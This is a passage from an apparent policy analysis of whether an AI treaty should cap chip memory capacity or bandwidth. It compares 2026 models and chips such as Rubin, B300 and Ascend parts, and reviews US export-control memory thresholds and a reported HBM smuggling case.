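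Long contexts are becoming more common, however. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps stay in the cache along with the prompt. According to Singh, this is pushing the context of a request from about 1,000 tokens towards 100,000 or even a million. At Llama's rate, a million-token cache for one user would take 516 GB. AI agents also lengthen contexts, because they accumulate files, web pages and the results of earlier actions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on one of its newest models, lists the HBM that caches take up among the main obstacles to cheaper service.

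Reasoning also raises the memory needed for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about 70 KB per token, less than Llama's, but a thousand parallel attempts of 100,000 tokens each would still need 7 TB of cache, two-thirds as much memory as the model's training state.

### The large models of 2026

Most of the largest models with published sizes are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The largest is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights, and Kimi's announcement describes it as the first open model of that size. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The table's figure for Large 4's active weights comes from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion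 parameter text output model*. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government programme.

| Model | Published in 2026 | Weights stored | Weights used per token | Weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2,800 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 1,000 GB |
| A.X K2 | August | 688 billion | 33 billion | 688 GB |
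| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in ordinary memory | 16 billion when writing | 552 GB |

All four models are mixtures of experts, and each uses less than 5% of its stored weights to process a token. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accept contexts of up to a million tokens. A.X K2 was trained to handle 128,000 tokens, and its context can be extended to 256,000.

Zhao and colleagues write that the memory demand of language models grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. Published model sizes do not support the first figure. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020 and Kimi K3 has 16 times as many, a growth rate of about 60% a year. Developers also now store each weight in fewer bits, so the memory needed for the weights has grown more slowly than their number. A tenfold increase every year looks implausible, even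 though longer contexts add to the demand and the leading American companies keep their model sizes secret.

Memory demand can also fall. DeepSeek (2026) is phasing out its 1.6-trillion-weight V4-Pro in favour of V4.1-Flash, which it describes as the better model. V4.1-Flash stores only 890 bytes per token in HBM, apart from a fixed amount for the most recent text, so a million tokens take about 0.9 GB. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates about 26 GB per million tokens for Kimi K3, assuming values for two dimensions that Moonshot has not published. Llama's 516 KB per token is therefore close to a worst case for current models.

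### Why capacity hardly limits large training runs

The training state of DeepSeek-V3, 10.7 TB, would fit on about 134 H100s. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips and the same 80 GB of memory. Together they had 164 TB of memory, 15 times the training state. The cluster was small by industry standards. Zhao and colleagues write that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could hold the training state of a model with 500 trillion weights, nearly 180 times as many as Kimi K3.

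Developers buy this many chips to save time. At 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 134 H100s would take about 1.8 years to perform the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, while 2,048 would take about six weeks. A developer with enough computing power to finish in a reasonable time has far more memory than the training state requires. Some of the extra memory holds activations and duplicate copies, which speed up the run, but developers can reduce both.

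In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion weights, about 60 times as many as the largest language model then had, would need 16 TB of memory and could fit on 1,024 Nvidia chips. They did not try to train one, because the arithmetic would have taken more than a year. According to Franzen, Mistral has now trained a model of that size in about two months on 4,000 chips. At 16 bytes per weight, the training state would take up only 4 GB per chip.

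华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reaches the same conclusion about Kimi K3. It notes that the weights alone would fit on about 70 chips with 80 GB each and that developers have known for years how to split a model over more devices. The difficulty is keeping thousands of chips busy once the model is split. The full training state would need about 560 such chips by the 16-byte formula, still a small part of a frontier cluster.

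Memory capacity is also a weak limit on training because a run does not use it up. Training a model on twice as much text takes twice as many operations but no additional memory. A FLOP limit of 10^24, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would have stopped DeepSeek-V3 a third of the way through its training, however many chips DeepSeek had. A memory limit of 10.7 TB would have allowed the whole run and any number of later ones. Under a memory cap, a developer could also train a smaller model for longer, which partly makes up for having fewer weights.

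A cap on a country's total memory would still limit training indirectly if every chip had a fixed amount, because it would limit the number of chips, but chip designers could change that amount. The method in *ZeRO* divides the training state among all the chips in a cluster and increases communication between them by about 50%. Divided among 2,048 chips, DeepSeek-V3's training state takes up 5.2 GB per chip. A country under a capacity cap could therefore build fast processors with perhaps a quarter of the H100's memory and own four times as many. Activations and communication would set a lower bound on the memory per chip, probably well below the H100's 80 GB.

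### Training on small clusters

Capacity matters more for a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Its 1,280 GB of memory can hold the training state of a model with 80 billion weights, or somewhat fewer because activations also need memory. The training state of Kimi K3 would need 35 times as much memory.

Whether memory or arithmetic is the tighter limit depends on the model's design. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so in that year they could train a dense model with 80 billion weights on only about 0.4 trillion tokens, or around 5 per weight. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion, or about 80 per stored weight. For the dense model, arithmetic would be a much tighter limit than memory.

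A mixture-of-experts model with the same 80 billion weights and DeepSeek-V3's proportions would use 4.4 billion of them per token. The cluster could train it on about 7.5 trillion tokens in the year, or 94 per stored weight, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Memory and arithmetic would limit the developer about equally, and memory would become the tighter limit if the developer were willing to train for longer than a year. The run would also use 20 times the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, in a cluster that nobody inspects. A memory limit on unmonitored clusters could at least keep the model small. Linking many such clusters would not help the developer much if each one had to store the complete model.

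The figure of 80 billion assumes that the developer doesn't offload part of the training state, meaning move it to the server's ordinary memory. If only the 16-bit weights and gradients stayed in HBM, they would take 4 bytes per weight, and the limit would rise to 320 billion weights. Offloading slows training. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving data between the two memories took up to half of the training time. A developer with a secret cluster and no deadline might accept the slower training.

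### Serving large models to many people

Limits on memory capacity most restrain operators that serve large models to many people at once, because they need to hold the whole model in fast memory, plus a cache for every user. *FengHuang* reports that large serving systems try to keep the weights' share of memory small and reserve most of the memory for caches. Park and colleagues likewise say that two things limit how many users a system can serve together, cache capacity and how long each user is willing to wait.

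Limited memory capacity also wastes processing power. An H100 breaks even between memory bandwidth and arithmetic at 295 users. If each had 128,000 tokens, their caches for Llama 3.1 405B would fill 19.5 TB, 24 times the space of the model's 16-bit weights. An operator with less memory would have to serve smaller batches and leave more of the processor idle. In this sense, the first premise of the case for a memory cap, that memory runs out before arithmetic does, holds for capacity.

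How soon memory runs out varies greatly between models. The estimates below assume a cluster of 16 H100s and 8-bit weights. They leave out working memory, so the cluster would actually serve somewhat fewer users.

| Model | Room left for caches | Users with 128,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 875 GB | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 609 GB | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 728 GB | about 6,400 |
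| Kimi K3 | None | The model does not fit |

Kimi K3 would not fit even with 4-bit weights, which would take about 1,400 GB. A provider would need a larger cluster, which would be subject to monitoring under MIRI's revised wording. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could serve almost 500 times as many people as Llama 3.1 405B from the same memory, although the two models were released only about two years apart. If negotiators had set a memory cap in 2024 based on how many Llama users it could support, the cap would now restrict a provider of DeepSeek's model very little.

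## Capping gigabytes or capping gigabytes per second

Negotiators would have to agree on whether to cap gigabytes or gigabytes per second before they could negotiate the limit, because the choice changes how chips are counted. Huawei's Ascend 910C and Ascend 950PR both carry 128 GB of memory, but the 910C reads its memory twice as fast. The two chips would count equally under a cap on gigabytes, but one 910C would count as two 950PRs under a cap on gigabytes per second.

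### The candidate units

| Unit | What the treaty counts | What it restrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GB held | The capacity of all of a party's AI chips together | How much model and cache data fits in fast memory | Bandwidth and arithmetic |
| Total GB/s held | The bandwidth of all the chips together | How fast the chips can write answers | Capacity and arithmetic |
| GB or GB/s per chip | The figure for a single chip | The quality of each chip | The number of chips |
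| GB produced per year | The capacity of the working memory that factories finish in a year | The growth of holdings | Memory that already exists, and its speed |
| Number of stacks | Finished HBM stacks, held or produced | How many chips a party can equip with HBM | The size and speed of each stack, and all other memory |

A party calculates either total by multiplying the number of chips of each model by that model's capacity or bandwidth, then adding the results. Ten thousand Nvidia B300s, with 288 GB and 8 TB/s each, total 2.88 million GB and 80,000 TB/s.

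Holdings of HBM keep growing under a production limit. The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027 (*DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027*, 2026). Freezing production at the 2026 level would therefore cut the expected 2027 supply by a third or slightly more, but the world would still add a full year's output to its stock.

Any limit on bandwidth is hard to apply to memory stacks that are not yet attached to a processor. A loose stack has a definite capacity, but its speed depends partly on the processor it is later attached to. A cap on total GB/s would have to ignore loose stacks or assign a standard speed to each type.

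Dividing a chip's bandwidth by its capacity gives how many times per second it can read its whole memory. If the memory is full and the model needs all of it for every token, this is also the most tokens per second that each user can get. A B300 can read its memory 28 times a second, and Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, 67 times. With the same model and the same users' caches in memory, Rubin could generate 2.4 times as many tokens per second. A cap on gigabytes limits how many users' caches fit in memory at once, but not how fast the chip generates tokens for those users.

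### The units applied to real chips

The next table gives the figures for five chips, one of them in two versions. Arithmetic speed is in H100-equivalents, calculated from 8-bit performance where the chip supports it.

| Chip | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | HBM stacks | Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 | 1.6 | probably none | 0.5 |
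| Ascend 950DT, small version | 96 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT, large version | 144 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B300 | 288 | 8.0 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 288 | 19.2 | 8 | 8.8 |

The Ascend figures come from Epoch AI or follow from its numbers. The 910C's arithmetic speed follows from its production totals, and the four stacks given for the large 950DT assume that its layout matches the small version's. The B300's arithmetic figure assumes the same 8-bit speed as the B200. Rubin's arithmetic figure follows from Nvidia's specification for a data centre with 40,000 of the chips. Rubin's bandwidth is the final figure in ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), which replaces the 22 TB/s Nvidia had announced.

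Each unit ranks the chips differently:

| Pair | By GB | By GB/s | By stacks | By arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C and 950PR | Equal | 910C, 2 times | 910C, 8 to none | 910C, 1.6 times |
| Large and small 950DT | Large, 1.5 times | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Rubin and B300 | Equal | Rubin, 2.4 times | Equal | Rubin, 3.9 times |
| 910C and small 950DT | 910C, 1.3 times | 950DT, 1.25 times | 910C, 2 times | 910C, 1.6 times |

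Comparing Rubin with the B300 shows the weakness of a cap on gigabytes most clearly. The two chips are a generation apart but have the same capacity, so a party could replace every B300 with a Rubin and report no change in total capacity. A cap on the number of stacks would not restrict this upgrade either.

A cap on bandwidth would also miss the difference between the two versions of the 950DT, which have the same bandwidth. The version with more memory can hold a bigger model or 50% more caches, which matters a good deal to a company serving long contexts.

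The 950PR appears to use no HBM, so a cap on HBM stacks would not cover it. A cap on gigabytes would cover it only if the treaty also counted slower kinds of memory.

### How a cap loosens as memory improves

The bandwidth of a stack depends on how many data connections (pins) it has and how fast each one runs:

Bandwidth of a stack in GB/s = number of data pins × speed per pin in gigabits per second / 8

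The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. A stack of HBM4 has 2,048 data pins, twice as many as in earlier generations. In Rubin, each pin runs at 9.375 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), which gives 2,400 GB/s per stack and 19.2 TB/s for all eight stacks.

Memory makers sell several sizes and speeds within each generation, so the following figures describe the stacks in particular chips.

| Generation | Chip | GB per stack | GB/s per stack | GB/s for each GB |
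|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | Ascend 910C | 16 | 400 | 25 |
| HBM3 | H100 | 16 | 670 | 42 |
| HBM3E | B300 | 36 | 1,000 | 28 |
| HBM4 | Rubin | 36 | 2,400 | 67 |

If a treaty allowed a party one million stacks, the party could replace HBM2E with HBM4 and raise its capacity from 16 million to 36 million GB and its bandwidth sixfold without exceeding the limit. The industry plans further increases. Epoch AI reports that 20-layer stacks are on the industry's roadmap and that Nvidia is developing its own base dies, which Nvidia says provide 30% more bandwidth than HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

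A cap on gigabytes stops growth in capacity but not in bandwidth. The last column of the table shows bandwidth per gigabyte, which fell between the H100 and the B300 because manufacturers increased the stacks' capacity faster than their bandwidth. It then more than doubled with Rubin.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, over the long run, the memory capacity of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about as often as their bandwidth, so the ratio between them barely changed. This is weak evidence that a cap on gigabytes would also hold bandwidth down, because chip designers in those years were free to increase both. Under a cap on gigabytes, they would be free to increase only bandwidth and would have a strong reason to do so.

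A cap in any of these units leaves more room for growth in arithmetic speed than in bandwidth, because arithmetic speed has doubled more than twice as fast as memory. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin performs about 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations per second as the GB200, a version of the B200, but has the same memory capacity as the GB300, the corresponding version of the B300.

Negotiators could respond by lowering the cap on a schedule. If bandwidth per gigabyte doubled every five years, a cap on gigabytes would have to fall by about 13% a year to hold total bandwidth constant. But the parties would have to agree on a forecast, and the jump from the B300 to Rubin would have proved most forecasts wrong.

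### Declared and achievable bandwidth

A manufacturer fixes the capacity of a stack when it bonds the DRAM dies together. Adding a die to a finished stack, or a stack to a finished package, is impractical, so the physical memory sets a firm upper limit on capacity.

The usable capacity can be lower than that. Nvidia sells Rubin in a 72-chip rack and an eight-chip server. ServerNews reports that Nvidia cut the server's memory from 2.3 TB to 2 TB and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB/s. Seven working stacks per chip, instead of eight, would give almost exactly these figures, although Nvidia has not given this as the reason. If a manufacturer shipped chips with a stack switched off, a treaty would have to say whether the idle stack counts. Counting it is safer, because a party might find a way to switch it back on.

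Bandwidth has no such fixed value. It depends on the speed that the DRAM and the base die can sustain, on the memory controller in the processor and on the clock setting in the chip's firmware. The history of Rubin shows how far the declared figure can move while the capacity stays at 288 GB:

- Nvidia first announced 13 TB/s, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%*. That works out at about 6.3 Gbit/s per pin.
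- In September 2025, Nvidia was pressing its suppliers for 10 Gbit/s per pin, as TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) reports.
- In January 2026, it launched the chip with a figure of 22 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware.
- In October 2026, it lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, describes this as a quiet edit to the specification sheet.

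TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reports Nvidia's explanation that the earlier numbers were preliminary targets and the final ones are what the system sustains in volume production. The hardware news site Wccftech says Nvidia struggled to run the memory faster because of the quality of the base dies from Micron and SK Hynix. A rating of this kind is a speed that nearly every unit can reach, so some units can probably go faster, though none of this suggests that Nvidia was hiding anything.

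It is hard to say how much faster. TrendForce gives a range of 8 to 11.7 Gbit/s for Rubin's pins. At the top of that range, the chip would deliver 24 TB/s, 25% more than its final rating.

A party that wanted to cheat could therefore declare a slow speed and raise the clock later. People have raised HBM clocks before. Owners of AMD's Radeon RX Vega 56, a gaming card from 2017, installed the firmware of the more expensive Vega 64 so that they could run the memory at or above the Vega 64's speed. The official ratings of the two cards were 410 and 484 GB/s, a difference of 18%.

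No published test seems to show how far this would work on a current AI chip. Faster signals produce more heat and more errors, and a large cluster tolerates errors less well than a gaming computer. Nvidia also signs its firmware cryptographically, which makes unauthorised changes difficult for a buyer. A state whose own companies design the chips would not face that obstacle. It could build controllers and base dies for a high speed, ship the chips with a low setting and raise it after the inspectors left.

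A treaty could deal with much of this by rating each stack at the highest speed known for its type, regardless of the declared speed or the firmware setting. A party with slow controllers would then use part of its allowance on bandwidth it does not have. At 11.7 Gbit/s, for instance, the treaty would rate a Rubin at 24 TB/s, and a party could hold a fifth fewer Rubins than under the official figure.

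### How designers would respond to a cap

The memory shortage of 2026 has been close to a trial run for limits on memory. Nvidia had announced Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, with up to 1 TB of HBM4E. In August, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Nvidia was testing at least three versions of the chip, some with less memory, partly because it might not be able to buy enough. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the samples included versions with 192 and 256 GB, both less than the current Rubin has.

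TrendForce listed four options, combining two generations of memory with two stack heights. The capacities and speeds below are calculated from TrendForce's pin speeds, assuming the chip has eight stacks and each die holds 4 GB in HBM4E or 3 GB in HBM4. The results for the shorter stacks match the two reported samples.

| Memory | GB per chip | TB/s per chip | Chips allowed by a cap of one million GB |
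|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4E, 12 dies high | 384 | 29–33 | 2,600 |
| HBM4, 12 dies high | 288 | 23–25 | 3,470 |
| HBM4E, 8 dies high | 256 | 29–33 | 3,910 |
| HBM4, 8 dies high | 192 | 23–25 | 5,210 |

Removing a third of the dies from a stack cuts its capacity by a third but leaves its bandwidth unchanged, because the stack keeps the same pins. The same supply of DRAM can then equip 50% more processors. TrendForce describes this as a choice between memory per processor and the number of processors that Nvidia can ship. Under a cap on gigabytes, a party could likewise switch to shorter stacks and gain 50% more processors and 50% more total bandwidth without exceeding its limit.

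TrendForce had not seen a final decision in August. By September, Nvidia was reportedly moving towards stacks of eight dies (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). Wccftech reports that Nvidia also reduced the design from four processor dies to two, which accounts for some of the drop from 1 TB. TrendForce writes that several cloud companies are also considering less HBM for the AI chips they design themselves.

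Most of the gain per gigabyte from Rubin to Rubin Ultra would be in bandwidth. For its forecasts, Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory, 31 TB/s of bandwidth and 38,000 TFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic. It gives wide ranges for all three figures. Per gigabyte, Rubin Ultra would have about 22% more arithmetic and 82% more bandwidth than Rubin in training.

This strategy has limits. Every additional chip needs a processor, so a party short of advanced chip factories could not take full advantage of the strategy. Epoch AI notes that if Huawei paired more computing power with each gigabyte, the bottleneck might move from memory to the output of SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its processors. Smaller memories also force an operator to spread a model over more chips, which then spend more time exchanging data. The total space for caches stays the same however many chips share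 it.

A cap on GB/s would push designers the other way, towards chips with a lot of arithmetic or a lot of slow memory. Such chips already exist for prefill. The 950PR has 80 GB for each TB/s, and Rubin has 15. With an allowance of 1,000 TB/s, Huawei could supply either 250 of the small 950DTs or 625 of the 950PRs. Together, the 950PRs would have 2.5 times as much arithmetic and 3.3 times as much memory capacity as the 950DTs.

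Nvidia announced a prefill chip of its own, Rubin CPX, in 2025. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes it as heavily favouring arithmetic over memory bandwidth. Nvidia planned to use GDDR7, which is cheaper than HBM, but *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (Schilling) reports that the chip is now due in early 2027 with HBM4. The change suggests that the lowest possible bandwidth is not always the best commercial choice, although a treaty could change that.

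If the treaty limited each chip separately, designers could get under the limit by splitting one large chip into two smaller ones. They might even do it without changing the hardware, by counting its chips differently. Epoch AI recounts that Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as "NVL144", counting each processor die, and later renamed it "NVL72", counting each package. A Rubin chip has 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth if "chip" means a die and 19.2 TB/s if it means a package, so the treaty would have to define the term carefully.

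### The case for each unit

Total gigabytes held is the easiest total to define, and it does not depend on firmware. A cap on it limits how many large models and long contexts a party can keep in fast memory, but does much less to limit how fast the party can compute with that memory. A party with one million GB in B300s could replace them with the same capacity in Rubins and get 2.4 times the bandwidth and almost four times the arithmetic throughput. A negotiator who wanted to freeze capabilities for a decade should find that hard to accept.

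If a treaty is meant to limit the large-scale use of AI, a cap on total GB/s fits that aim better than a cap on total GB, because bandwidth usually limits how fast models generate text. It would also reflect the large upgrade from the B300 to Rubin. However, it would hardly slow pretraining, and unless the parties agreed on standard ratings, they would be relying on a number that firmware can change.

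Limits per chip are convenient because an inspector who knows a chip's model can look up its memory capacity and bandwidth. They suit rules about which products a company may sell, but they are weak limits on a country. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, with a total of 49 TB of memory and about 1,230 TB/s of bandwidth. Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubins has 21 TB and 1,400 TB/s. A ceiling of 4 TB/s per chip would prohibit the Nvidia system and allow the Huawei one, although their total bandwidths differ by only 12%. The ceiling would still make computing more expensive, because Huawei's system takes up 16 racks and uses far more chips.

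Capping annual production is attractive because few companies make HBM and the cap would apply before the memory reaches a data centre. But it would not cover memory that a party already holds, so a party that began with a large stock would keep its lead for years. Even a party that complied fully would have more memory every year. The total would shrink only if the cap were well below the rate at which old chips wear out.

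Stacks are easy to count because they are discrete objects. But a cap on stacks would let bandwidth grow sixfold between HBM2E and HBM4, and it would reward a party for buying the newest memory. It might work for a freeze of a year or two. A longer treaty would need a separate weight for each type of stack, which would amount to capping gigabytes or gigabytes per second.

Capping both total memory capacity and total bandwidth would block the simplest ways around either cap. Suppose the limits were one million GB and 30,000 TB/s. A party that used only B300s would reach the capacity limit first, at 3,470 chips. A party that used only Rubins would reach the bandwidth limit first, at about 1,560 chips, less than half as many as the capacity limit alone would allow. Shorter memory stacks would not let the Rubin party have more chips, because each chip's bandwidth would stay the same, and slower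 memory with high capacity would not help the B300 party, because capacity is already its limit.

A double cap requires the parties to negotiate and verify a second number, and it still allows newer chips to provide more arithmetic. The 1,560 Rubins would provide about 13,800 H100-equivalents, compared with 7,900 for the 3,470 B300s. Even so, the combination looks better than any single unit, provided the treaty calculates bandwidth from the type of stack rather than the owner's declaration. If the parties could agree on only one of the two totals, a cap on gigabytes would be easier to enforce, but they would need to lower it regularly as memory became faster.

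## Memory thresholds in US export rules

A treaty that capped memory would need a legal definition of the quantity it caps. US export rules already contain several such definitions, because the US government has tried since 2024 to limit the memory that reaches Chinese AI developers. These definitions determine which products need a licence and do not cap memory, but companies have had to apply them to real chips, and smugglers have reportedly found a way around one of them.

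### Bandwidth per square millimetre

The first US control on HBM itself took effect in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to export HBM to China if its memory bandwidth density is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The rule also covers HBM that foreign companies make with certain American technology, since it would otherwise miss South Korea's manufacturers. If the buyer is a Chinese company, the bureau refuses the licence by default.

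The measure is a ratio:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s / area in square millimetres

One of the H100's stacks delivers 670 GB/s. If it covers 110 square millimetres, its density is 670 / 110 = 6.1 GB/s per square millimetre, about three times the threshold of 2. A stack of that size would have to be slower than 220 GB/s to fall outside the control. When the bureau published the rule, every HBM stack in production was above the threshold. An exception covers HBM with a density below 3.3 if it goes to packaging sites under conditions that include accounting for the stacks.

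The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth because chip designers could get around a limit on each stack by using more stacks, which it expected to add little to the cost of a chip. If the limit were 500 GB/s per stack, for example, two half-size stacks of 335 GB/s each could replace one of the H100's without a licence. Their density would still be 6.1, because each would take up half the area. Density also separates HBM from consumer DRAM, which moves far less data for its size.

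The control covers any DRAM above the density threshold, whether or not it meets the HBM specifications published by JEDEC, a standards body. The bureau does not explain this choice, but the likely reason is that a manufacturer could otherwise change a detail of the design and sell the result under another name. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei announced plans for "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. A treaty that relied on JEDEC's standards might not cover it.

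The area in the formula is a possible weakness. If a stack sits in a package, the bureau divides the package's bandwidth by the package's area. Read literally, this rule would let a company put one H100 stack in a 20 by 20 mm package and declare a density of 1.7. Nobody seems to have reported such a case, and the bureau might well reject the argument, but a treaty could avoid the problem by always using the stack's area.

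A treaty could use density to decide which memory counts, then cap the total in gigabytes or gigabytes per second. Density could not be the unit of the cap itself, because a million H100 memory stacks have the same density as one.

### HBM that is already attached to a processor

The control does not cover packages that combine HBM with a processor if "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". The Bureau of Industry and Security considered its existing limits on processors sufficient for these packages. Its main concern was HBM sold separately, which Chinese companies were importing to build their own AI chips.

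The processor limits are based on TPP, in some cases together with TPP per unit of chip area. The lowest threshold is a TPP of 1,600, about a tenth of the H100's. A package whose processor has a TPP below 1,600 therefore falls under every processor threshold, however much HBM it contains.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to treat HBM as evidence about the processor, under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories often could not tell from a customer's design how fast the finished chip would be, and customers could lie about it. Officials therefore presume that a processor made with reasonably modern technology is a restricted AI chip. One way to rebut this is for the factory or an approved packaging company to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages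 without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The bureau argued that controls work better with technical measures that companies in the supply chain can verify. A company that packages a chip knows whether it contains HBM, which partly supports the idea that memory is easy to check. But this test checks only whether HBM is present, and a package with few transistors passes with any amount of it.

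The same rule corrected a memory definition that was six weeks old. To decide which Chinese memory factories to restrict, the bureau had classed DRAM as advanced if it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. That figure came from a theoretical model in an industry roadmap, and some of the DRAM the bureau meant to cover turned out to be less dense. The bureau lowered the threshold to 0.20 and added a test based on the number of through-silicon vias in each die. It also changed "gigabytes" to "gigabits" in a note, which had been wrong by a factor of eight. An export agency can fix such mistakes by itself, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on the correction, and a party that benefited from the mistake might refuse.

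### The H20 as a yardstick

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two.

The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below one of the processor thresholds, which starts at 2,400. Because the limits on arithmetic did not cover the chip, the government restricted memory bandwidth, the chip's strong point.

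A well-known chip is a convenient reference point because anyone can look up its bandwidth. The phrase "or a combination" is harder to apply. It could mean adding the two bandwidths, but Nvidia's disclosure contained no formula. An agency can settle such questions privately with the company concerned, but treaty parties would need a published formula because each would have to check the others' calculations.

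### Total DRAM bandwidth

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling AI chips to China. Since January 2026, the bureau has reviewed license applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. It still applies a presumption of denial to chips above either limit. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

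| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| H200 processor with six of Rubin's HBM4 stacks (hypothetical) | 15,824 | 14,400 | No |

The hypothetical chip shows why the bandwidth limit matters. It has the same processor as the H200, so a limit on arithmetic alone would allow it, but it could generate answers for a small number of users up to three times as fast as the H200 does.

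Both limits are about a third above the H200's figures, which would have left Nvidia room to design a somewhat better chip for China. The bureau prevented this by requiring that any chip already be on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A treaty meant to last for years could hardly exclude every new chip, so its drafters would have to expect chips designed to fall just under its limits.

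The bureau defines total DRAM bandwidth as the "aggregate memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second between the IC and" its DRAM, where IC means integrated circuit, or chip. The total counts both DRAM inside the package, such as HBM, and DRAM outside the package, such as GDDR. This definition is broader than the 2024 one and would suit a treaty better. For example, it would cover Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably has no HBM, at 1,600 GB/s.

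The definition also addresses DRAM elsewhere in a data centre, which a chip can read through its links to other machines. The bureau excludes this traffic if it is already part of the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and counts all other traffic to DRAM "regardless of wherever those circuits are located and however those circuits are accessed".

Leaving interconnect bandwidth out of the memory bandwidth figure avoids counting a link twice. But although applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, the January 2026 policy doesn't limit it, so a designer could move some of the memory to a shared pool, reach it through the interconnect and stay under 6,500 GB/s. Adding the two bandwidths together, as was perhaps the intent of the H20 requirement, would remove this advantage, but it would also penalise fast links that have nothing to do with memory.

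The bureau also does not specify which speed to use in calculating total DRAM bandwidth, although an independent laboratory must confirm the applicant's figures. For TPP, it specifies the highest theoretically possible speed. A treaty would need to be more precise about bandwidth for a chip like Rubin, whose official bandwidth has changed more than once.

Applicants must report a chip's "copackaged DRAM capacity", but the bureau neither defines the term nor sets a limit for it. The plain meaning is the gigabytes of DRAM in the same package as the processor. That would exclude GDDR on the circuit board and leave unclear whether to count a stack that the manufacturer has switched off. A drafter who wanted to cap total gigabytes could borrow the wording for bandwidth, which covers DRAM inside and outside the package, but would have to write the rest of the rule.

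### HBM on decoy processors

The exclusion for packages whose main function is processing has reportedly given smugglers a way to get HBM into China. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) described an early case in April 2025. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only distributor of HBM in Greater China, was shipping HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design company. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL attach the memory to a cheap processor, then sent the packages to China. The exports were technically allowed because the processor was slow enough to stay under the limits on arithmetic.

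Chinese companies could then melt the solder and remove the memory. Patel and colleagues suspected that the companies involved made this easy by using weak, low-temperature solder. They also noted that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply just after the HBM controls took effect. The timing is suggestive but does not prove where the memory ended up.

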